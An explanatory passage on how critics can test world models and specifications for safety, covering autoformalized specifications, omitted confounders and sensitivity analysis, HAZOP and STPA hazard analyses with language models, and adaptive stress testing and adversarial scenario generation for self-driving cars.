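One good way to choose is to look for cases on which two candidate specifications disagree, as the two stopping rules for the car did. A solver can search for these cases. For "only students are enrolled" and "no professor is enrolled", it would find an enrolled professor who is also a student, or an enrolled person who is neither. The expert is then asked whether the case should be allowed, and the answer eliminates at least one candidate. If the solver proves that there is no such case, the two candidates mean the same thing and the expert doesn't need to choose between them.

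Candidate specifications usually come from running the same language model many times, but the model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, counting from zero, the answer is 1. Of 30 specifications from one language model, five were correct, but eight shared an error that permits the answer −1 for every list, so a vote among the 30 would select the error.

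Dai and colleagues try to break this pattern by making the language model express the requirement in two different formal languages. The method works as follows:

1. The language model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small languages from them, with each fragment serving as a ready-made expression. Both languages can express every draft, but they divide it up differently, so the language model can't translate from one to the other word for word.
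3. The language model formalises the requirement ten times in each language.
4. A solver compares the results. The method accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to one written in the other language.

The researchers tested this on two sets of programming tasks. They counted an accepted specification as correct if it permitted the reference outputs and ruled out the outputs of deliberately broken programs. For the harder set, it also had to rule out the outputs of real incorrect submissions. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was higher than with the best of three simpler methods, by 12.0 per cent in relative terms on the easier set and 42.9 per cent on the harder one. For example, with GPT-5.4 mini on the harder tasks, about 50 per cent of the accepted specifications were correct, compared with 28 per cent with voting.

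However, the method usually approves no specification. It approved one for 30 per cent of the easier tasks and 9 per cent of the harder ones, while voting approved one for 73 and 49 per cent. Approving fewer specifications is probably the right tradeoff for safety work, since the language model had produced a correct draft for only 39 per cent of the easier tasks and 13 per cent of the harder ones. Voting must therefore have approved a wrong specification for most of the harder tasks on which it approved one.

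The second language reduces shared errors but doesn't remove them. On the easier tasks, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 25 per cent of cases within a single language and 22 per cent across languages. On the harder tasks, the figures were 10 and 6 per cent. The specifications in both languages come from the same drafts, so a misunderstanding that affects all the drafts can appear in both.

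Disagreement between specifications can be as useful as agreement. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't say what the answer should be if the second word is empty. In one of the two languages, eight of ten specifications required "false" for that case. In the other, all ten required "true". Either set alone would have made the answer seem nearly certain. Together they show that the requirement is ambiguous and identify the exact case the user needs to clarify.

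### Bugs in verified software

Errors like these also survive in systems whose builders spent years carefully writing the proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proof relied on a false assumption. The researchers then built a testing tool that focuses on those boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

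The two bugs found in the verified zlib program in April 2026 fit the same pattern, since both were outside what the proofs covered. Neither investigation sampled verified software at random, so they don't show how often it fails. But they suggest that a critic with limited time should start with the list of assumptions and the code that has no specification.

### Specifications in ordinary language

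Many important specifications contain no formulas, so a solver can't search them for counterexamples. The standards for mobile phone networks are an extreme case, with almost 200,000 pages in the 2025 edition, and errors in them can let attackers track users or cut off their service. In *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find such errors. They used the standards body's records of approved corrections, which give the old text, the new text and the reason for each change. They selected 200 security-related corrections, showed the models only the old text and asked what was wrong with it. Another language model compared the answers with the recorded reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, found the weakness in about 127 cases within five attempts.

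Dong and colleagues also trained a small language model as a specialist critic and tested it on clauses linked to 30 known attacks. It flagged all 30. But the researchers had picked the relevant clauses by hand and included enough context to understand them. In the real standards, a weakness may arise from two clauses in different documents. A perfect score on known flaws also doesn't show how often the critic raises false alarms. Dong and colleagues warn that too many unverified objections could overwhelm analysts, and they recommend that people keep making the decisions.

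AI developers also write model specifications, which set out in ordinary language how a company's language models should behave. The principles in these documents can conflict, much as the rules about the child and the van did. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts by generating requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. For example, a user might ask for frank business advice when the most profitable plan would treat some customers unfairly. The researchers gave the requests to twelve language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how far the responses differed. More than 70,000 requests produced strong disagreement. When the researchers studied such cases more closely, they found principles that contradict each other or leave too much room for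 interpretation.

This method also searches for a distinguishing case, but it compares language models instead of formulas. It is less precise, since two models may differ only because their developers want different things. Disagreement among models from the same company is better evidence of a flaw in that company's document. Agreement is harder to interpret, because if the models all misread a principle in the same way, their answers would match and the search would miss the case.

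## How can critics find what a model leaves out?

A variable that the author never considered is harder to find than an ambiguous word, because nothing in the text refers to it. The original car model left out the van, but every line of it was true on a dry road, so a critic who checked the lines one by one would have found nothing wrong.

Causal graphs, which show each variable as a dot and each direct effect as an arrow, make omissions easier to discuss. In the car's graph, arrows run from speed, reaction time and grip to stopping distance. Anyone can test those arrows, but missing arrows are also assumptions, and they are easier to overlook. An author who draws no direct arrow from rain to stopping distance assumes that rain matters only through grip. An author who leaves out a variable usually assumes that it isn't a confounder, which is a variable that affects both the action and the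 outcome.

### When an omission reverses the answer

Suppose the author learns the effects of braking from recordings of human drivers. Let X be how hard a driver brakes, in m/s², and let U be the free distance behind the car, in units of ten metres. Apart from a fixed starting level, the true harm from rear collisions on some scale is

$$\text{harm} = 1 \cdot X - 4 \cdot U.$$

Harder braking adds harm and free space removes it. But drivers look in their mirrors and brake hard mainly when the road behind is clear, so U rises by 0.5 on average for each extra unit of X. A model without U gives braking the credit for the free space:

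$$\text{estimate} = 1 + (-4) \times 0.5 = -1.$$

Suppose one driver brakes at 4 m/s² with 20 metres free behind, and another brakes at 6 m/s² with 30 metres free. The second driver's harder braking adds two points of harm and the extra space removes four, so the harder stop looks safer by two points. A car that learned from this would brake harder to protect itself from the van.

In general, if the action has a true effect β, the omitted variable has an effect γ, and the omitted variable rises by δ per unit of the action, a linear model estimates β + γδ, where γδ is the omitted-variable bias. More recordings don't shrink this bias, but they make the wrong estimate look more certain. The model predicts well while people are driving, because their hard stops do cause less harm. It fails once the car brakes hard regardless of what is behind it. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell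 Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) draws the same distinction for visibility. A model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without capturing how safety changes when visibility deteriorates.

The bias disappears if either γ or δ is zero, so a critic who alleges it has to show that both are nonzero. But an omitted variable can be dangerous even if it doesn't bias this estimate. For example, ice that appears at random is unrelated to how hard drivers choose to brake, but it still lengthens the stop.

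Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) give a real example from hospital records in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*. They estimated how mechanical ventilation affects deaths among the intensive-care patients who receive it, adjusting for age, sex, a standard severity score and other measurements. In all three databases they used, ventilation appeared to raise mortality. Doctors would strongly reject that conclusion, because they ventilate patients who are struggling to breathe, and the records don't fully capture how badly they are struggling. Medical knowledge exposed the problem here, and Plečko and colleagues note that data alone can rarely rule out a hidden confounder.

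### Tests a critic can run

Data can still refute some models. If rain affects stopping distance only through grip, then wet and dry stops with the same grip should be equally long on average. Statisticians call this conditional independence. If the wet stops are longer, the graph is missing an arrow or a variable. Perhaps rain also blurs the camera and delays braking. This test can't reveal that the graph omits the distance behind the car, because the graph already has an arrow from braking to harm, so it doesn't predict that the two are independent. A graph with arrows between every pair of variables predicts no independences, so it passes automatically, like a vacuous specification.

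A critic can also sort the model's prediction errors by place, hour or weather. If harm is worse than predicted every weekday at eight in the morning, the model probably lacks something connected with rush hour. However, the fitting process can compensate completely for an omission, leaving no pattern in the errors. If the free distance rose by exactly 0.5 units with each unit of braking, the model with the wrong sign would predict every recorded stop perfectly. A factor that never varied in the recordings would also leave no pattern.

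Negative controls are outcomes that the action cannot affect but the suspected missing factor can. For example, braking can't change how often a rear sensor warned of a close vehicle in the previous ten seconds. If there are fewer warnings before hard stops, something other than the braking connects the two. The test doesn't identify that factor, and it misses any factor that doesn't affect the chosen control.

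The most powerful test is an experiment that changes one variable. If a coin toss decides how hard the car brakes, braking no longer depends on the free distance, so δ is zero and the estimate comes out near the true value of +1. This works even if nobody has thought of U, but only if other vehicles follow the car during the experiment, because there are no rear collisions to record on an empty track. A trial in July also can't show what happens on ice.

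Plečko and colleagues suggest another approach, questioning the people whose decisions produced the data. A confounder influences the decision, so the decision-maker must have had access to it. A doctor would find it easier to compare two patients who seem equally ill in the records, and explain why only one was ventilated, than to list every unmeasured cause of ventilation and death. A critic could likewise show a driver two stops with the same speed, road and obstacle and ask why one was gentler, which might reveal that there was a van behind the car.

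In a partly simulated test with ten hidden factors, matched pairs of patients revealed a hidden factor more often than random pairs did. The researchers then tried the method on real records, using the language model BERT instead of a doctor to analyse clinical notes. They judged 17 of the 20 most frequent factors to be highly plausible confounders, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. But adjusting for these factors didn't significantly change the estimate, and ventilation still appeared harmful. The researchers suspect that the notes mention even important conditions for too few patients. So a critic can name the right variables, but the model may stay wrong if those variables aren't measured properly.

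### How strong would the missing factor have to be?

Critics can use sensitivity analysis without naming the missing factor, because it calculates how strong any such factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) traces the idea to a 1959 argument by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues about smoking. If smokers have nine times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers and a hidden factor explains all of the difference, that factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a factor.

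VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this reasoning into a single number, the E-value. Suppose a hidden factor is a times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk by b. It can create an apparent risk ratio of at most ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a and b both equal to E, and the result equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

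If the ratio is below 1, the analyst uses 1/RR instead. Suppose gentle stops end in a rear collision 3.6 times as often as hard ones. The E-value is 3.6 + √(3.6 × 2.6), or about 6.66. A factor could explain the whole difference if it were 6.66 times as common in gentle stops and multiplied the collision risk by 6.66, but not if it were weaker in both respects.

An E-value of 6.66 would be reassuring in many medical studies, but not here. A rear collision requires a vehicle behind the car, so the presence of one multiplies the risk by far more than 6.66. As b grows, ab/(a + b − 1) approaches a. Vehicles close behind would therefore need to be only 3.6 times as common in gentle stops, and drivers who watch their mirrors could easily produce that ratio. A critic should compare the E-value with the factors that could plausibly exist in the system at hand.

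For linear models, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, propose the robustness value. It uses t, the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients:

$$f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}}, \qquad RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

With t = 4 and 400 degrees of freedom, f is 0.2 and the robustness value is about 0.18. A missing factor that explained 18 per cent of the remaining variation in both braking and harm could therefore reduce the estimate to zero. If rain, which the analyst has measured, explains 5 per cent of each, the missing factor would have to be several times as important as rain to do this. The comparison helps only if the missing factor resembles the measured ones. Neither measure covers a hazard that never occurred in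 the data.

### Searching by guide word and by control action

Safety engineers have long had to look for hazards that no data contain. They use structured lists of questions to make themselves consider cases they might otherwise skip. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team goes through a process part by part and applies a fixed set of guide words to what each part is meant to do. For the repaired car, which should brake at 3.6 m/s² when an obstacle appears, the search might look like this:

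| Guide word | Deviation | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No | The car does not brake | Brake failure |
| More | It brakes at 7 m/s² | The van hits the car |
| Less | It brakes at 2 m/s² | Ice |
| Late | It starts to brake after 0.8 seconds | Rain on the camera |
| Reverse | It accelerates | A fault in the motor control |
| Part of | Only the wheels on one side grip | The car turns into the next lane |
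| Other than | It brakes for a shadow | A stop that following drivers don't expect |

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, starts from a different picture of accidents. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. The braking car and the van are a good example, since neither has to malfunction for them to collide. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action they ask four questions, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out. Applied to the brake command, they are:

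- Is it dangerous if the command does not come? The car hits the obstacle.
- Is it dangerous if the command does come? A hard stop causes a collision with the van.
- Is it dangerous at the wrong time or in the wrong order? The car brakes too late to stop.
- Is it dangerous if it lasts too long or ends too soon? The car stands still in a live lane, or rolls on into the obstacle.

Analysts find the van through the second question because they have to imagine the worst surroundings in which the car might brake, but somebody still has to think of traffic from behind. If the drawing contains only the car, its brakes and the obstacle, a team can answer all four questions and miss the van. A complete table shows that the team considered everything in the drawing, but the drawing may be incomplete.

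### What language models find

Language models can fill in such tables quickly. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that produces about 200 rows in 20 minutes, but Liang and Sin had too few industrial studies to validate the rows against.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models, including GPT-4o, the same diagram of a chemical process and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 per cent on measures of similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Much of the similarity presumably came from standard wording. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which roughly 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates. GPT-4o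 dates from 2024, and newer language models may do better.

Results for STPA are also mixed. In the early study *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. After a single request, it found some unsafe control actions that human experts had missed, but missed some that they had found. When experts examined each answer and asked follow-up questions, the combined list included everything in the original human analysis and more. Compared with a general prompt, a prompt that followed the structure of STPA raised the share of correct items by about six percentage points but produced 1.5 fewer correct items per control action.

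Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses that both ChatGPT and Gemini produced alone. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), however, describes language models as effective at working through an STPA checklist. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote.

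The largest of these tests concerns a car that accelerates without a command. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models, including GPT-5.5, with certified engineers on 3,000 cases from industrial safety analyses. The models were very good at identifying who was at risk, but the best score for reproducing the engineers' account of how the accident would happen was only 0.2 out of 1. The models often left out curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and nearby traffic, the kinds of omission that critics are supposed to catch. In one case, the engineers described a collision on a downhill road with a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The language model described a straight road and gave no distance. The scenario printed in the study includes the distance but not the slope, so some of the low score may reflect information that only the engineers had.

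The language models also had to classify the risk. Of the cases that engineers had rated as needing special safety measures, the models wrongly rated 14.9 per cent as needing none. When Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41 per cent. Reasoning at length may therefore lead a critic to drop a correct objection.

Language models can also suggest confounders. Xiang and colleagues gave four language models summaries of four published health studies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 E-values correctly, while DeepSeek was off by up to 0.23. Each language model then named three possible confounders per study, and the researchers considered the suggestions plausible. These results are weak evidence of skill because there were only four studies and the researchers didn't measure an error rate. One of Gemini's suggestions for an Alzheimer's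 study was whether patients kept taking their medicine, which probably isn't a confounder in the usual sense because it happens after treatment begins.

Adding critics also produced many duplicates. For the study of smoking and lung scarring, the four language models made twelve suggestions that covered only about four topics: exposure at work, genes, pollution or second-hand smoke, and earlier lung disease. The overlap may mean that these are the right answers, or that the models all miss the same things.

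*VIGOR+* (2025) points out that a confounder proposed by a language model can sound plausible but carry no useful statistical information. It suggests returning the statistical results to the language model so that the model can revise its proposal. Language models also make mistakes when they draw arrows between variables that are already known. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) reports that they consistently see too many causal links, which leads to many false alarms and therefore low precision.

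The share of hazards that everyone missed is much harder to measure than the share of valid suggestions. Researchers can count the items on an expert's list that a language model missed, but the expert's list may be incomplete too. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete, because new kinds of failure often become visible only through accidents. He also warns that engineers who start from an AI-generated list may stop looking beyond it, so a team should make its own list first.

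### When critics can always name one more variable

No model includes everything, so a critic can always name another missing variable. As with the van, the judge should uphold such an objection only if the critic shows that the factor occurs, how it changes the outcome, and by how much.

The slope of the road meets that test. On a 5 per cent descent, gravity reduces braking by about 0.5 m/s². On a wet road this leaves the car with 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, less than the 3.6 m/s² it needs. From 11.7 m/s it stops in 25.4 metres and breaks the 25-metre rule. The van loses the same amount of braking and needs a gap of 11.7 metres but has only ten, so it hits the car. An objection about an extra passenger's weight would probably fail. More weight makes the car harder to stop, but it also presses the tyres harder onto the road, and the two effects roughly cancel as long as the brakes are strong enough.

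This rule is sensible, but it can exclude real flaws whose size nobody can estimate yet. The author can respond to those flaws by widening the model's uncertainty. If the model allows the braking of both vehicles to fall to 3.5 m/s², the earlier equations still have a solution, in which the car drives at no more than 11.2 m/s and brakes at 3.25 m/s². The car's maximum speed is half a metre per second lower, but the proof now covers a wet 5 per cent descent. It also covers worn tyres, loose gravel and other causes of weaker braking, even ones nobody has named, as long as both vehicles can still brake at 3.5 m/s² or more.

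This works because slopes, tyres and gravel all affect a quantity already in the model. The van introduces a new kind of outcome, so no range of braking values would have included it. An author can allow for many unknown causes of a known effect, but critics still have to look for effects that the model can't represent.

Some critics of the guaranteed-safety framework go further and argue that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first reply is convincing, though a world model makes an assumption easier to attack only if somebody has written it down. The second is weaker, because a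 system could plan well with an internal model that no critic can read.

### Allowing for what nobody has named

Statisticians have a way to include a model's errors in the model. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, describe an observation z under conditions x as

$$z = \rho\,\eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + e.$$

Here η is the model's prediction with parameters θ, ρ is a scaling factor and e is measurement error. The new term, δ(x), is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best parameters. (It is unrelated to the δ in the formula for omitted-variable bias.) If the car model predicts 21 metres and careful tests average 22.5, the discrepancy at that speed is 1.5 metres when ρ is 1. Without this term, the analyst might change the braking value to fit the tests and get the wrong answer at other speeds.

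A discrepancy term is useful for checking safety margins. The repaired car was supposed to stop in 24.9 metres, so an error of more than ten centimetres would break the 25-metre rule. But changing the braking value may fit the data as well as changing the discrepancy, and low-speed tests reveal little about the discrepancy at high speed. The term also corrects only quantities that the model predicts, so a correction to stopping distance can't reveal a rear collision.

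NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on nuclear risk analysis, distinguishes uncertainty about a model's parameters and structure from completeness uncertainty, which concerns sources of risk that are absent from the model. Some of these are known omissions, such as a type of fire that analysts chose not to model. For those, analysts can estimate an upper limit on the risk, extend the model or restrict what they claim. A contest between AI systems could adopt the same practice by requiring the author to list every omission critics identify and give a reason for leaving it out.

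Nobody can calculate an upper limit on the risk from sources that no one has recognised. Nuclear regulators instead rely on safety margins and on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same assumptions. For the car, head restraints would be one such layer, because they reduce injuries in a rear collision whether or not anyone thought of the van.

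## What have automated attacks on simulators shown, above all for self-driving cars?

A simulator is a world model that people can run as a program. Critics can use it to search for dangers without listing them first, by putting a simulated car through thousands of situations and seeing which ones end badly. Developers of self-driving cars rely on this because real crashes are rare and nobody wants to cause one for a test.

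The search can target either the driving system, meaning the software that controls the car, or the simulator. When it targets the driving system, the simulator only provides the surroundings, but to find flaws in the simulator, the critic has to compare it with reality. The two targets are easy to confuse, and a simulated crash may come from a flaw in either. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian, the developer should repair the software if it misjudged her speed, or the simulator if it let her jump three metres sideways. It is more dangerous when a flaw in the simulator prevents a crash that would happen on a real road. For instance, if the simulator gives wet roads the grip of dry ones, no search inside it will reveal the danger of skidding.

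### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random tests consist mostly of uneventful driving, but an adversary that can do anything will find too many crashes. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, when no driving system could avoid it. They therefore look for the most likely failure.

They set up the search as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty. An AI agent controls the surroundings. At each step it sees the state s of the simulation and chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. The system under test responds, the simulation moves on, and the agent receives a reward:

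$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here R_E is a bonus for causing a failure, d is the distance by which the run missed a failure, and p is the probability of the disturbance under a model of the surroundings. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent gets the most reward by causing a failure through the most likely chain of events.

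Suppose the agent has found two ways to cause a crash. In one, a pedestrian steps out late (a chance of 1 in 100) and the camera fails to detect her for a second (1 in 10). The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −6.9. In the other, an oncoming car swerves into the lane (1 in 1,000,000), which scores −13.8. With a bonus of 100 for a crash, the totals are 93.1 and 86.2, so the agent prefers the first. The bonus has to be large because, without it, the first crash would score −6.9 while a run in which the car passes the pedestrian at two metres would score about −2, and the agent would learn not to cause crashes.

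*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes how an agent rewarded for likely actions may take only those and never find a failure. The agent can use the miss distance to tell when it is getting closer to one, but a good measure of distance can be hard to define. Koren and Kochenderfer used an exploration algorithm, Go-Explore, without any such measure. It found failures at a simulated pedestrian crossing, in scenarios that other learning methods couldn't solve.

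Lee and colleagues tested their method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They had only the compiled software and could not read its internal state, so the agent chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same run, the agent could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there. The researchers searched for near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported their findings to the development team. For cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, more efficiently discovered failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the original search algorithm.

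The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was meant to replace and rewarded the agent for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. A developer can use the same approach to check whether an update has introduced a danger.

Adaptive stress testing finds a specific failure but doesn't estimate the total probability of failure, which would require adding up the probabilities of every path to a crash. The method also depends on p, which is part of the world model and may be wrong. If p assigns almost no probability to a pedestrian hesitating, the agent will have little reason to try it.

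### Writing scenarios as programs

Engineers also need to specify which situations a search should cover. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) distinguishes four levels of detail: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario might be "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing", whereas a concrete one gives every position and time the simulator needs.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses Scenic, a language in which a short program defines a family of situations and how probable each one is. In the paper's scenario, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, pauses and then walks on. The program sets ranges for three quantities: the time before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 metres) and the length of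 the pause (1 to 3 seconds).

A second tool, VerifAI, picked values from these ranges, ran each simulation and checked whether the centres of the car and the pedestrian stayed more than 2.5 metres apart, as the safety rule required. Engineers call this falsification because the tool searches for violations rather than trying to prove there are none. VerifAI scored each run by the smallest distance between the centres minus 2.5 metres, so a negative score meant a violation and a small positive one a near miss.

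About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated tests broke the rule. The violations had no simple relation to the three quantities, so an engineer who tried a few combinations by hand could easily have missed them.

### Do simulated failures recur on a real track?

Fremont and colleagues then repeated seven of the tests with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, for 23 runs in all. The simulator contained a detailed copy of the California test site, made from laser scans and photographs.

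| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and surrounded by other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Test cases that failed in simulation were unsafe on the track in 62.5 per cent of runs, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Those that passed in simulation were safe on the track in 14 of 15 runs (93.3 per cent). These results are good evidence that simulation can help choose track tests, which are expensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

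The figure for passes is harder to generalise, because all 15 runs used one kind of encounter at one site and could not reveal hazards that were absent from both the simulator and the track. The one exception was also serious, since the dummy's centre came within 1.94 metres of the car's on the track after staying 5.85 metres away in simulation.

The three safe runs of simulated failures also do not show that the simulator was wrong. Both failure tests produced safe and unsafe runs on the track, even though the researchers tried to repeat them exactly. In another test, the smallest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. A flaw that causes a crash in half of all attempts is still real, so a single safe run is weak grounds for dismissing it.

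Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings and traced the six unsafe runs to three parts of the driving system. In four, the likely cause was planning, because the car kept switching between yielding and going ahead. In one, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The car ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, so these results are weak evidence about today's cars.

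The tests also exposed a weakness in the safety rule. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, but its side is 0.95 metres away, so a pedestrian beside the car can be less than 2.5 metres from its centre without being in much danger. Some of the violations on the track weren't near-collisions, and in those runs the specification needed repair as well as the software.

To measure the simulator's errors, the researchers simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the timings achieved on the track. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing. A distance of 1 can mean that the paths differ by a metre at one point or that one of them runs a second late. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, and repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by about 1 to 4. Engineers could transfer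 a guarantee from the simulator to the road by requiring extra clearance, but only if they could prove a small enough upper limit on the difference between real and simulated paths. The measured differences were too large for this, given a safety distance of 2.5 metres. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was realistic enough to find failures but not accurate enough to support guarantees.

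### From rigged tests to crash rates

A search that looks for crashes will find far more of them than ordinary traffic contains. To estimate how often a car would crash on the road, engineers can use importance sampling, which Lee and colleagues mention as an earlier way to speed up the discovery of rare events. The tests make dangerous situations more common, and the analysis then gives each result a weight to undo the exaggeration. If p(x) is the probability of a situation in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests, the estimate from N tests is

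$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once in every 10,000 encounters, but the simulator makes it happen in half of them. Each test with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Of 1,000 tests, 500 include a cut-in, and the car crashes in 50 of those and in no others. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000 encounters. Ordinary tests would need more than five million encounters to estimate it equally well.

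If the adversary acts at many steps during a run, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 0.00003. Because weights can vary greatly between runs, a few runs may dominate the average. A learned adversary should therefore behave normally most of the time and interfere only when it could cause a crash.

The choice of adversary affects how many tests the estimate needs more than whether it is correct. Fremont and colleagues describe work by Feng and others that selects tests using a simplified stand-in for the car, fitted to human driving. They warn that the stand-in may miss the subtleties of AI-based driving software. A poor stand-in would waste tests on harmless situations, but the weights would still make the estimate correct on average, as long as the tests included every situation that can cause a crash.

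But if the tests leave out ice, the estimated crash rate will not include crashes on ice. The estimate can also be wrong if the tests include a situation too rarely. Suppose a certain kind of crash occurs once in 1,000 real encounters but only once in 100,000 tests. Each such crash in the tests then gets a weight of 100. Most sets of 1,000 tests won't contain one and will give a rate that is far too low, while a set that does will put the rate at about one in ten.

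The weights also cannot correct an error in p. If drivers really cut in once in 1,000 encounters, the crash rate estimated in the first example is ten times too low, however many simulated tests the engineer runs. The only remedy is to check p against records of real traffic.

### Making recorded traffic dangerous

Many recent methods begin with a recording of safe traffic and look for a small change that makes it dangerous. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, first identify the vehicle whose behaviour does most to prevent a crash, such as one that gives way at a junction. For vehicles on crossing paths, they use the score

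$$\frac{\text{relative speed}}{\text{difference in arrival times} + 0.5}.$$

A car with a relative speed of 10 m/s that will reach the crossing point two seconds after ours scores 4. A car with the same relative speed that will arrive 4.5 seconds after ours scores 2, so the first car is the better choice for the attack.

A diffusion model, which produces traffic by gradually removing noise from random paths, then generates a new version of the scene. As it does, the method pulls the chosen vehicle towards the crossing point and shrinks the gap in arrival times from two seconds to one second halfway through the process, and to 0.2 seconds when it is 90 per cent complete. The same model generates the other vehicles' reactions, so if it gets those wrong, the crash may come from a flaw in the simulator.

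Jing and colleagues tested CounterScene on 100 recorded scenes. In runs of 8 to 10 seconds, it caused collisions in 22.7 per cent of scenes, against 12.3 per cent for CCDiff, which they call the strongest earlier method. Its vehicles also stayed about 10 per cent closer to their recorded paths than CCDiff's. Another method, STRIVE, reached 15.3 per cent, but its paths strayed about 45 per cent further from the recordings than CounterScene's. On a second dataset, CCDiff led CounterScene by 14.1 to 5.4 per cent after three seconds, and the two tied at 40.2 per cent after seven. CounterScene's advantage in collisions therefore depends on the data and the length of the run, but its advantage in realism held throughout.

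Choosing the right vehicle mattered mainly for realism. When the researchers changed only the selection method, collision rates ranged from 8 to 11 per cent, with random selection at 10 per cent. But CounterScene's selection kept the paths about 28 per cent closer to the recordings than the next best method did. If the attack chooses a vehicle that barely interacts with the car, it has to force that vehicle into strange behaviour to cause a crash.

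These percentages are not crash rates for real cars, because every method generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous one, and nobody knows how often real drivers would behave that way. Closeness to the recorded path also doesn't prove that a manoeuvre is plausible, since a simulated driver can stay near that path and still do something no real driver would.

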